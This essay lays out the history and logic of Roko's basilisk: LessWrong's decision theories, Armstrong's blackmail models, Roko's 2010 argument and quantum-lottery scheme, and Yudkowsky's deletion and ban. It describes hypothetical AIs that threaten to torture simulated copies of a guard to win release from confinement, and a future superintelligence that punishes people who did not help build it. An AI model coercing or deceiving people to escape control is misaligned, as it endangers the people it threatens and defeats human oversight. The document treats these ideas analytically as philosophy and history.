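# Roko's Basilisk: The 2010 Argument about Acausal Blackmail and What Followed

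## The forum and the ideas the argument used

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a benevolent future artificial intelligence (AI) might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it on the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years, and the ban did more than the post to make the argument famous. The name now refers to both the argument and the AI in it.

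Roko wrote for people who shared a vocabulary and many assumptions, some from academic philosophy and some from Yudkowsky's essays. Earlier in 2010, another member had written two posts about threats and blackmail. Without that background, it is hard to see why some people took the argument seriously and others thought it plainly wrong.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong was about how to reason and decide better, and its core text was a long series of Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences. Anyone could read the site and, after registering, write on it. Readers voted contributions up or down, and they usually voted down strange speculations without a moderator stepping in.

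The forum's parent organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had helped to found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People at SIAI expected that somebody would eventually build an AI far more capable than any human, and that such an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. They wanted to work out beforehand how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that preserves human values. The forum classed this danger as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

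Donations mattered so much because of an expected-value calculation. With about seven billion people alive in 2010, an act that lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a billion saves about seven lives in expectation, and far more if one also counts the people who would have lived later. Anyone who accepts this calculation and thinks a small organisation can change the probability at all will conclude that almost no other use of money does as much good. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to LessWrong, collects examples of this reasoning. One member wrote in April 2010 of working as a programmer and donating as much as possible to SIAI. A talk about the institute's work gave an estimate of about eight lives saved per dollar. Luke Muehlhauser complained that critics took this figure out of context. Anna Salamon wrote in 2014 that her estimate had come down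 since 2009 but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. RationalWiki's editors chose these quotations to embarrass, so they are poor evidence of what a typical member believed, but they do show that some members saw no obvious limit to how much they should give, short of everything they had.

The habit of multiplying the size of a harm by the number of people affected also shaped the forum's moral discussions. Yudkowsky had argued in 2007 that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than letting a vast enough number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. For a reader who agreed with him, the horror of torture was not enough to rule out that a benevolent AI might hurt a few people for the sake of many.

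### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts, given what one believes and wants. Rival theories usually lead to the same choice, but they differ when somebody else can predict that choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem.

A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, sets out two boxes for a player. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega makes its prediction and sets the contents of the boxes before the player chooses.

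Under causal decision theory (CDT), the player should choose the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the chance that it holds the million is *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*. A player who follows CDT therefore takes both and, with a predictor this good, nearly always leaves with $1,000.

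Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the player chooses the act that would be the best news about the state of the world. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is then a sign that it contains the million, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. A player following EDT therefore takes only the opaque box, and would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

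Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers leave richer, but they answer that Omega has set up a situation that rewards irrational people. Decision theorists have long accepted that it would be better to be irrational in some situations, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and his first example is blackmail.

Yudkowsky did not accept that answer. His timeless decision theory (TDT), which he wrote up in 2010, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. On this view, Omega must have modeled the player's decision procedure to predict the choice, so the player's deliberation and Omega's model are two runs of the same calculation and must give the same answer. If that answer is "one box", Omega has put in the million, so TDT takes one box.

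The prisoner's dilemma shows the same split without a superhuman predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player is an exact copy with the same information. A player following CDT treats the copy's move as a fact the player cannot influence. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* dollars for cooperating and 15*q* + (1 − *q*) dollars for defecting, which is always at least a dollar more. The player therefore defects, the copy reasons identically, and each gets $1. A player following EDT cooperates because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy is cooperating too. A player following TDT cooperates because both players run the same decision procedure, so they can only get $10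 each or $1 each.

EDT and TDT agree here but for different reasons, and they can disagree elsewhere. In one example, a gene makes people enjoy smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading, EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the gene. TDT sees no reason to abstain, because the gene does not contain a model of the smoker's reasoning. For TDT, the correlation has to come from the decision procedure itself, and in an ordinary dilemma between two strangers it may not. TDT supports cooperation there only if both players use TDT and each knows that the other does. An exact copy meets that condition automatically. Much of the later dispute about Roko's argument concerns whether a human being and a future AI could ever meet it.

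TDT was also unfinished. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky's long paper on it put off formally stating the algorithm, so people on the forum in 2010 were often arguing about what the theory would recommend once completed.

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a full plan of what to do after each possible observation. In one of Dai's examples, an agent sees a coin land heads, then hands over $100 and gets nothing for it. The agent does this because Omega, the predictor in the example, pays out on tails only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

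These ideas all rely on precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action that one would otherwise have no reason to carry out when the time comes. Schwarz observes that it is uncontroversial that a player who can bind himself to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction should do so. CDT also recommends this, since binding himself at that point causes the million to be there. He adds that such a player turns his future self into an automaton that executes a plan and no longer decides anything. The dispute is therefore about agents who have not bound themselves. TDT and UDT recommend that these agents act as they would have wished to bind themselves to act, while CDT does not, because the time for binding themselves has passed.

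### The AI that LessWrong had in mind

The AI in Roko's argument is the one SIAI hoped for. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He wanted to avoid writing a fixed list of moral rules into a machine whose power would outlast its makers' opinions. Yudkowsky called the proposal obsolete almost at once, but people on the forum still discussed it as a current plan in 2010. CEV leaves open what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be, so one could ask whether they might include something nasty.

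Members also tended to assume that the first such AI would become a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. No court or competitor could stop a singleton from carrying out a plan it had committed to.

The argument also assumed a particular view of personal identity. Yudkowsky held that a mind is a pattern of information processing and that a computer running the same pattern would be running the same person, so people should care about what happens to an exact copy as they care about what happens to themselves. The idea that a mind is a pattern follows fairly naturally from materialism. The claim that a copy is the same person is more contentious, since the copy begins to have different experiences as soon as it exists, and one could well regard it as a twin. An AI that can run copies of people can threaten anyone who identifies with those copies, including people who died long before it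 was built. RationalWiki's editors argue that the basilisk is meaningless without this view of identity, because the target would not feel the copy's pain, but this overlooks other reasons to give in. Somebody might pity the copies, fear that the AI will arrive within their own lifetime, or wonder whether they are already a copy.

### An AI in a box, and a countess

That last worry is the subject of "The AI in a Box Boxes You", which Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong on 2 February 2010. In the post, an AI sealed in a computer can communicate with its guard, Dave, only through a text terminal. It threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. It adds that it will put each copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that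 refuse to let it out. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

If Dave believes the AI, he should expect several million minds to be having this experience, only one of which is the original. He cannot observe which one he is, so by counting he is almost certainly a copy. A copy will suffer if it refuses, and it releases nothing if it agrees, because it has no real door to open. A Dave who cares mainly about himself will therefore agree. The original reasons the same way and opens the real door. The argument works even if Dave does not care about his copies, as long as he is unsure whether he is one.

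Readers on the forum raised several objections. Some doubted that an AI could reconstruct a man from a conversation on a terminal. Another reader replied that an inaccurate copy would have no way of knowing that it was inaccurate. Yudkowsky wrote that he would always press the reset button, so any AI able to simulate him would also know that the threat was pointless. He thought the right policy was obviously to ignore blackmail and accept mutually beneficial trades, but admitted that he did not know how to derive this policy, because the derivation depended on parts of TDT and UDT that nobody had worked out. Another commenter noted that resetting the machine might not end the threat, because the AI could commit itself to torturing the guard later, using whatever computing power it gained if it escaped by some other route.

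Armstrong's next post on the subject, *The Blackmail Equation* (10 March 2010), was more important for what followed. It described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at an SIAI workshop on decision theory, which Armstrong said was "filtered through my own understanding". In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron wants money to keep quiet. Each would lose 100 units of utility if the affair were exposed, and payment would move 10 units from her to him. She can pay or refuse, while he chooses a tactic, a rule for how he will respond to whatever she does.

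| Baron's tactic | Countess's payoff if she pays | Countess's payoff if she refuses | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: silent if she pays, reveals if she refuses | −10 | −100 | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word: always silent | −10 | 0 | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth: always reveals | −110 | −100 | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail: reveals if she pays, silent if she refuses | −110 | 0 | Refuse | 0, 0 |

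As the baron considers each tactic, he supposes that she already knows he has adopted it and works out her best reply. This spares him from having to model her modelling him, and so on without end. Only blackmail brings him a profit, so he adopts it and she pays. He never has to reveal anything, so the harm he would suffer by carrying out the threat doesn't affect his calculation. Armstrong remarks that the baron could just as well have promised to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar.

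All of this depends on the baron being truly bound to carry out his threat. If the countess refused and he were free to reconsider, silence would give him 0 and revelation −100, so he would keep quiet. One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part of the problem, which is committing credibly to an act one would rather not perform. Armstrong supposed that two AIs could make their commitments credible by exchanging source code, since each could then see what the other would do. He also required that the countess treat the baron's tactic as a fixed fact she cannot influence, and that the baron know this about her. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong pointed out that Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem. Omega makes the contents of a box conditional on the player's choice, and the player has no conditional strategy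 to use in response. An agent that rewards people for what it predicts they will do is therefore not very different in structure from one that threatens them.

But if the countess is the sort of person who refuses whatever the baron does, and he can see this before he picks a tactic, blackmail gives him −100 and silence gives him 0. He therefore stays silent, and she ends up 10 better off than a countess who pays. The first question under the post was what would stop her from having committed to refuse in advance. Some commenters replied that whoever commits first wins. Others said that "first" means nothing for a program, whose code already settles how it will respond. Armstrong had written that the countess could not raise herself out of the weaker position, and Yudkowsky told him that he had misunderstood the point. One commenter insisted that the workshop had concluded only that a countess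 designed in a particular way is open to blackmail. Armstrong revised the post and conceded that the two programs he had written out worked when matched with each other but might loop forever against any other opponent. The model thus shows that blackmail can be profitable between agents of this kind when one of them holds the advantage, but not that an agent using TDT must give in.

RationalWiki's editors credit the March post with introducing "acausal blackmail" as an implication of TDT. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target predicts what the threatener would do, with no message or physical influence passing between them. Armstrong used neither that phrase nor the theory's name in the post, though he did write of "timeless AI's". His baron and countess know each other and could talk, but once the countess can learn the baron's tactic by reading his code, he no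 longer needs to send her a threat. From there it is easy to imagine a countess who works out the tactic of a baron not yet born.

### Basilisks and information hazards

A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The modern sense of the word comes from "BLIT", a science fiction short story that David Langford published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In the story, a terrorist stencils walls with a pattern called the Parrot, which kills anyone who sees it, and protects himself with goggles that distort his view. After the police arrest him, he finds in his cell that his memory is piecing the true pattern together from the distorted glimpses, and it kills him. The story uses the word "basilisk" only as a secrecy classification. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford recalls how other novelists picked up the idea, including Greg Egan, who put a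 "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk" into *Permutation City*. The SF Encyclopedia entry on the theme describes such images and concepts as inputs that halt or crash the mind, as bad data crashes a computer.

According to RationalWiki, the user jimrandomh made the comparison with "BLIT" in a comment on Roko's original post, and another user, cousin_it, first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The two are only partly alike, because the pattern in Langford's story acts directly on the brain and kills whoever sees it. Roko's argument could do its supposed harm only to a reader who had understood it, and only through another agent's later choice. The argument could also frighten people whether or not it was sound.

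The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the wider term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause harm. An unsound argument that merely frightens people does not strictly count, though Yudkowsky later used the term when he explained why he had objected to Roko's post. Instructions for making a poison are a familiar information hazard, and they mostly endanger people other than the reader. A basilisk is a rarer kind that endangers the person who reads it. It is awkward to warn people about one because a warning detailed enough to convince them may also pass on the dangerous idea.

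## The argument Roko posted in July 2010

In July 2010 Roko was a prolific and well-respected contributor to LessWrong and, according to RationalWiki, an intern at SIAI. He set out his argument in two posts, on 22 and 23 July. The first, which survives with its comments, was about the social disadvantages people face for giving to unusual causes. The second proposed a solution for those people and, in doing so, described the threat from a future AI. Yudkowsky deleted the second post within hours, but RationalWiki kept a copy, which the anthropologist Beth Singler cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. RationalWiki, the LessWrong wiki and IFLScience all quote the central passage in the same words, although the two wikis disagree about much of the episode.

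### The donor's problem

Roko opened *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* by arguing that markets pay people for producing what others want, so even selfish people spend their days being useful. Charity offers no such reward. If a donor gives to whatever does the most good per dollar, the benefit is spread over billions of strangers, each of whom gains a tiny amount and takes no notice of the donor. The donor's friends, children and possible partners lose out, and they do notice.

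He borrowed this idea from public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how self-interest shapes political decisions. A standard result in that field is that a few people with a lot at stake tend to beat a large public in which each person has little at stake. Sugar growers, for example, lobby hard for a tariff, while shoppers who each lose a few cents don't bother to oppose it. When an altruist harms the small group for the sake of the large one, the small group retaliates and the large one does nothing in return. Roko called this the altruist's burden.

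His evidence was fairly thin. He wrote that the partner of somebody "vitally important in the existential risks movement" had pressed that person to do less for the sake of the relationship, and that his own family and friends had come to see him as weird. He added that believing the world is in grave danger, when only a select few understand this, makes a person feel like a cult member. He also cited psychological research in which romantic thoughts led men to spend more on conspicuous luxuries and led women to help more in public but not in private. Roko himself said that each study was only a small amount of evidence. The studies suggest that people use money and kindness to impress others, but they don't show that friends punish donors.

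Another member, multifoliaterose, had claimed that people who give a large share of their wealth to carefully chosen charities end up happier. Roko replied that anyone can become just as happy by making a small gift without doing any research, because people's satisfaction hardly depends on how much good their money does. He thought that any argument that self-interest and the general good match perfectly had to contain a mistake, like a design for a perpetual motion machine. In a later edit, he conceded that someone who gives perhaps 5% of disposable income to a conventional charity can do very well personally and still help people, but he maintained that giving more involves a trade-off.

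Several readers thought Roko had misidentified the cause of the trouble. One said that partners want attention and would resent an expensive hobby just as much. Another said that donors who followed the standards of the charity evaluator GiveWell would probably have no such problems, and that futurist causes create friction because other people find them strange. If so, the burden Roko described fell mainly on people like those at SIAI.

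RationalWiki's summary of this post is imprecise. According to RationalWiki, Roko presented SIAI as the most important thing in the world, and some SIAI donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. Roko did not mention SIAI in the body of the post, and he described pressure on one person to participate less, with no mention of money or a break-up. SIAI came up in the comments, where Yudkowsky argued with a sceptical reader about whether he could have done the same work in his spare time. In the same thread, somebody suggested donating "100% of your disposable income to SIAI", the share that Roko's imagined AI would expect.

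### The threat

The second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", addressed the same donors and considered what would happen after a "positive singularity", an explosion in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity. Roko wrote that the resulting singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to the cause. People then ignoring the problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while many of those trying to reduce the risk would find it a living hell. Donors would therefore be punished by their friends for giving and by the AI for giving less than all their disposable income, while people who had never heard of the subject would escape both.

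RationalWiki's quotation of this passage leaves out two sentences that the LessWrong wiki prints. In the first, Roko says an AI would do this because the prospect of punishment would lead people to donate more, making a positive singularity more likely. In the second, he says that CEV might act this way "if it were an acausal decision-maker", meaning an agent that, like one using TDT or UDT, considers how others predict its choices as well as what its actions cause. Without these sentences, Roko's conditional argument reads like an unconditional prediction. The steps of the argument are as follows.

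1. A good singleton would want to have come into existence sooner, or with greater probability. Roko took this for granted, as most of his readers would have. RationalWiki's editors spell out the reasoning: more than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them has a strong reason to want an earlier start. Roko's own sentence is about the chance of a good outcome and not about its date, but either version gives the AI something to gain from donations.

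2. A threat of punishment would raise donations. Roko argued for this, though only in a sentence, by calling the threat an incentive. He also offered one piece of evidence that people could take it seriously: somebody at SIAI had worried about it so much as to have "terrible nightmares". This shows that the idea could frighten a person. It does not show that frightened people give more.

3. The people concerned can foresee the threat before the AI exists. Roko assumed this. He needed it because the AI sends no message, and a threat that nobody anticipates cannot change what anybody does.

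4. The AI would therefore precommit to carrying out the threat. Roko did not derive this from a worked-out decision theory, and he could not have, because TDT had no finished statement. He wrote "may have" and "might", and made the claim conditional on the AI deciding acausally.

5. People who have thought about the threat are the likeliest targets. Roko asserted that if donors gave more in order to avoid punishment, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" them. The LessWrong wiki supplies a reason, which is that such people have a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads.

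The last step, Roko's remark that thinking about punishment makes punishment more likely, holds only for donors who still give less than everything. An AI gains nothing by threatening people who have never considered the threat, because they could not have acted on it, so it would aim the threat at people who had thought about it. But a donor who thinks about the AI and then gives everything has done what the threat was meant to achieve, so the AI has no reason to punish that donor.

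In his post of 22 July, Roko wrote that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5% of their disposable income to charity, so an AI that demanded 100% would have to punish almost everyone who knew about the risk. In the next day's post, he suggested that the victims might instead be "the least generous half" of existing risk reducers. He did not choose between the two standards, which would affect donors differently. Under a fixed demand, donors know how much they have to pay, but if the AI punishes the bottom half, each donor has to outgive the others, and half of them suffer however much they all give.

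RationalWiki's editors describe the AI as simulating people, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the copies. Roko's central passage is about "current existential risk reducers" living in a world after the singularity, so a reader who expected the AI within a normal lifetime could feel threatened without caring about copies at all. Roko also did not use Armstrong's suggestion that the reader might already be a simulation.

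Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He aimed this at readers who agreed with Yudkowsky about torture and dust specks. If building the AI one day sooner saves 150,000 lives, a great deal of punishment could be justified by a simple count of lives.

### Alice and Bob

The hardest step to follow is the one from a useful threat to an AI that would carry it out. The LessWrong wiki explains it with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Roko did not use these names. Alice knows Bob's exact source code and is certain that he will exist one day. Bob could be programmed to do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. They never meet, and Bob never sends her anything.

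To use invented numbers, suppose Alice loses 10 units by leaving the money and Bob gains 50. If he punishes her, she loses 100 and he loses 1, because punishing takes effort.

By the time Bob acts, Alice has either left the money or not. If he follows CDT, he will not punish her, because he would lose 1 unit and could not change what she did. Alice can see this by reading his code, so she keeps her money and Bob ends up with 0. A more frightening threat would not help him, because she knows he would not carry it out.

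If Bob follows TDT, he reasons differently, because Alice predicts his behavior by, in effect, running his code in her head. Her prediction and his decision are two runs of one calculation, so when Bob considers what it should produce, he has to count its effect on her as well. If the answer is "punish Alice if she leaves nothing", she predicts this, compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100, and leaves something. Bob gets 50 and never has to punish anyone. If the answer is "never punish", she predicts that too, and he gets nothing. So under TDT, it seems Bob should be the kind of agent that punishes.

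Alice does not have to be certain that Bob will exist. If she thinks the probability is *p*, she expects to lose 100*p* by refusing, so she pays whenever *p* is above 0.1. A worse punishment lowers that threshold. With a punishment of 10,000 units, any chance above one in a thousand would be enough, so a severe enough threat could trouble a reader who thought the scenario very improbable.

The case for punishing assumes that Alice will do whatever is best for her once she has read the code. If she would refuse no matter what she read, Bob does better to leave her alone, as Armstrong's baron does with a countess who always refuses. The wiki's editors are therefore right to qualify their claim that the later agent can "(seemingly)" blackmail the earlier one. Decision theorists still had to determine whether it is rational for Alice to respond to what she reads or to refuse regardless.

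Roko's donors also know less than Alice, who has Bob's exact source code. A donor in 2010 had only the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", some essays and an unfinished decision theory, and nobody could use these to simulate a particular AI in their head and find out what it would do.

The other difference is what the money does. Alice's money makes Bob richer, and he will exist either way. A donation to reduce existential risk is supposed to make the AI more likely to exist, but an AI deciding whether to punish somebody already knows that it exists. To care about how its policy affects that probability, it has to judge the policy as if it did not yet know this. UDT does this explicitly. It is much less clear whether TDT does, so the Alice and Bob example makes Roko's case look a little more straightforward than it is.

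### The quantum billionaire trick

In his title, Roko promised donors a solution. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett III proposed at Princeton in 1957 and Yudkowsky had defended on the forum as obviously correct. According to this interpretation, the universe branches during a quantum experiment so that every possible outcome happens in some branch. Discover's *Play the Quantum Lottery* describes a lottery based on this idea, with a winner chosen by counting the decays of radioactive caesium. Under many-worlds, everyone who enters has at least one future self who wins.

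In Roko's scheme, a donor buys a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to give all the winnings to AI research. In some branch the ticket wins and the donor gives away the fortune, while in all the others the donor loses only the price of the ticket. According to RationalWiki, Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain with the AI. His scheme also included acausal trade (bargains between agents who can only predict each other) with unfriendly AIs in other branches.

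This would appeal to someone with the altruist's burden, because the donor's family sees a cheap ticket and an almost untouched salary. If the AI judges people by their policies, the losing donor has followed the same policy as the winner and so deserves the same treatment. And if copies in other branches are the same person, as Yudkowsky held, then the person who lost a dollar is also the person who gave away the fortune.

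An ordinary lottery may not split the world in the right way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Lotteries & MWI* points out that lottery odds reflect our ignorance of how the balls are moving, not quantum probabilities, so the same numbers might come up in nearly every branch. Bruce (2004) takes the opposite view in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*. He argues that the tumbling drum is so chaotic that a tiny difference in the position of a distant electron soon changes where the balls go. A donor could avoid the question by picking the ticket's numbers with a quantum random number generator. Some branch would then contain the winning ticket even if the same numbers were drawn in every branch.

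The more serious doubt is whether buying the ticket increases the amount donated. Each branch has a weight corresponding to the probability of its outcome. If a $1 ticket has a one in 200 million chance of winning $100 million, the donor who buys it gives away a weighted average of 50 cents across the branches, which is less than the ticket cost. In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a later debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that no amount of splitting can raise the expected value of the future. Another replies that it could, if value depends on how events are distributed across branches. For Roko's plan to benefit, one enormous donation would have to do more good than the same weighted sum in small gifts, perhaps because it can pay for a whole research programme. This is possible, but it would be an equally good reason to buy the ticket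 for a donor who had never heard of many worlds.

It is also unclear why the AI would accept the ticket. In almost every branch, the person would have given nothing, and the AI would have to credit them with a gift made in another branch. An AI that could set its own terms, as the baron does in Armstrong's model, would do better to demand the donor's income. So the trick works only if the AI is powerful enough to make people obey but accepts very little from them.

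Gambles of this kind were familiar on LessWrong. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* was a reply to a proposal called "Quantum Russian Roulette", in which a quantum device kills all but one of a group of rich players and the survivor takes the money. Its inventor argued that each player would experience only waking up $750,000 richer. Roko's version kills nobody. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing all this himself, he answered "sure".

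### An argument against CEV

Roko's lottery ticket suggestion was for donors. He also concluded that the AI's designers should not build it on CEV, because the plan was flawed if an AI that pursued humanity's extrapolated wishes would torment the people who had done most to create it. The LessWrong wiki states his conclusion more broadly, saying that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about those wishes, because doing so would damage the values the AI was supposed to protect.

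Roko accepted that a certain kind of AI would punish people who failed to help it, but he concluded that nobody should build it, rather than that people should help it. He wanted a different specification for a Friendly AI and did not object to the aim of reducing existential risk.

He said so most plainly in an exchange with David Gerard, a commenter who was also active on RationalWiki. Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the gates of SIAI rather than more money. Roko replied: "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He then proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

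Gerard's objection damages the argument more than Roko's cheerful reply suggests. The AI has a reason to threaten people only if the threat increases support for building it. If enough people respond by trying to stop the project, the threat makes the AI less likely to exist, and an AI that could foresee this would not make the threat. Roko himself joined the mob, so the threat had the wrong effect on him. His case against CEV therefore works only if other donors are more easily frightened than he was, or at least if the AI expects them to be.

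According to the LessWrong wiki, other readers' main objection was that the AI, once it existed, would have no real reason to carry out its threat. People would already have made or withheld their donations, and torturing them over it would waste resources without advancing any of the AI's plans.

RationalWiki's editors emphasise a different response. They report that some commenters complained that Roko had put them in more danger by letting them read the post, since the AI would now know they had been warned. The editors say these readers found the reasoning compelling. Some may have, but a person can object to being exposed to a risk even while thinking it very small.

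Readers seem to have rejected the article. According to a comment under the post of 22 July, the deleted article had a score of −8, which is poor for a popular contributor. The score does not show how many readers found the argument silly and how many thought it reckless to publish.

The objection that the AI would have no reason to follow through is right about an AI that reasons like the CDT version of Bob. But Roko's claim was about an AI that decides acausally, which might still have a reason to follow through even though the donations are in the past. His critics still had to show that such an AI would leave people alone, and the thread closed before anyone did.

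## The deletion and the five-year ban

In a comment under Roko's second post, Yudkowsky quoted the sentence about the person at SIAI who had nightmares, called Roko an idiot and explained, partly in capital letters, why nobody should publish such an idea. He then removed the post and all the comments, and left a notice forbidding members to discuss the topic. According to RationalWiki, he deleted everything within four hours. The ban formally lasted until 2015, though the moderators enforced it unevenly.

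### The comment and the deletion notice

Yudkowsky's main claim was that people bring the danger on themselves. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a motive to follow through on blackmail only if its target thought about it "in SUFFICIENT DETAIL". In the Alice and Bob example, Bob profits from being a punisher only because Alice can read his code. Someone with no detailed idea of what a future AI would do is not responding to that AI, so it would gain nothing by punishing them.

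Roko had also said that thinking about the punishment makes it more likely, but Yudkowsky set a much stricter condition, that a person must know enough to model the blackmailer. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough, and was not sure that he did himself. By his reasoning, Roko's readers were almost certainly safe. He conceded this only near the end of the comment, after the point where RationalWiki's quotation stops.

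Yudkowsky also thought he knew the right policy, an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no party can do better by changing only its own. An AI that foresees a refusal has no reason to threaten, just as the baron has no reason to threaten a countess who always refuses. Yudkowsky had said much the same in a comment on Armstrong's post in February, but in July he still could not prove it. He wrote that people should not think about distant blackmailers in detail until somebody had a better version of TDT and a formal proof.

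These two pieces of advice seem inconsistent. Someone who is certain to ignore blackmail can safely think about it, because an AI that modelled this person would predict a refusal. Not thinking about it makes some sense as a stopgap, since it protects people who might give in and is a safeguard in case Yudkowsky was wrong about the equilibrium. But people can't stop thinking about something on command, and anxious readers now had an expert's warning along with a reassurance that the expert could not prove.

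Yudkowsky wanted to leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a Friendly AI. He added that such an AI would probably cancel out whatever blackmailed people had done for their blackmailers. A blackmailer that foresaw this would have no motive, since it would expect to gain nothing. Here the Friendly AI protects people from blackmail, whereas in Roko's post it made the threat. In the comment, Yudkowsky wrote about "superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers" in general, and CEV appeared only in the passage he quoted from Roko.

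Yudkowsky said he banned the post because it might cause nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. He called the post stupid, and complained that people could be clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. On a plain reading, he was crediting Roko with such a thought. He told puzzled onlookers that Roko had done something that "potentially" gave superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things, and that people should be extremely careful not to do this.

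In the deletion notice, he gave only one of these reasons. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would have been enough to shut down the discussion even if none of the issues in it were real, "which is hopefully the case". He ended with "KILLTHREAD", an order from his days on SL4, an earlier mailing list. Members who saw only the notice would have thought he was protecting people's mental health, though "hopefully" hints at the worry he had expressed in the comment about what an AI might do.

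### Protests and Roko's departure

Members complained in the July 2010 open thread, a page for miscellaneous discussion. Several had not read the post and had to guess what was in it. One wanted the post restored and called the danger an "infinitesimal far-fetched chance of an AI going wrong". Another defended the deletion, arguing that a comment is almost certainly not worth having if it increases the chance of such a disaster by even a trillionth of a percent.

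A trillionth of a percent of seven billion lives is only 0.00007 of a life, so the argument works only if one also counts the vast number of people who might live in the future. It also assumes that somebody can tell whether a post raises or lowers the risk, which a critic denied. The critic wrote that deleting posts on such grounds made the members look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which would hinder their work and so might itself increase the danger. Without very strong reasoning, the same excuse could justify almost anything.

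The angriest protester imagined what it might justify, such as members punching or killing people who increased the chance of an AI going wrong. This protester had not yet read Roko's post but claimed to have a backup of everything on the site, including all of Roko's writing and the comments Yudkowsky had deleted, which would mean Yudkowsky could no longer destroy every copy.

Other members begged people to stop looking. One warned that the discussion would make readers curious and that they would overestimate their ability to correct for this, and told them to stop reading anyway. The warning ended with a line in a simple letter-substitution cipher, a poor way to deter a forum full of people who liked puzzles. The line decodes to "No really stop looking. Curiosity resistance fail."

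The behaviour of those who had read the post was some evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing a leaked decryption key for film discs in 2007, its users republished the key everywhere. Roko's post had not spread like that when members discussed it in the open thread, and one of them suggested that its readers must have agreed it was dangerous. One reader said the post was dangerous in two ways. The first harm was unlikely but extremely bad. The second was milder, but the post itself contained evidence that it had already happened. Some people may just have been deferring to Yudkowsky, however. One member who thought others should not look for the post was willing to take Yudkowsky's word for it because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI.

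Roko left the site and, according to RationalWiki, deleted all his posts and comments. Yudkowsky had banned the topic but not Roko. Some members complained that his deletions left gaps in old discussions, while others said they did not blame him after the way Yudkowsky had treated him. But he may not have objected to losing the post itself. A member who had read it said that Roko seemed to agree, after some discussion, that spreading the idea was a real danger. A participant in a later exchange assumed that he had wanted the post taken down.

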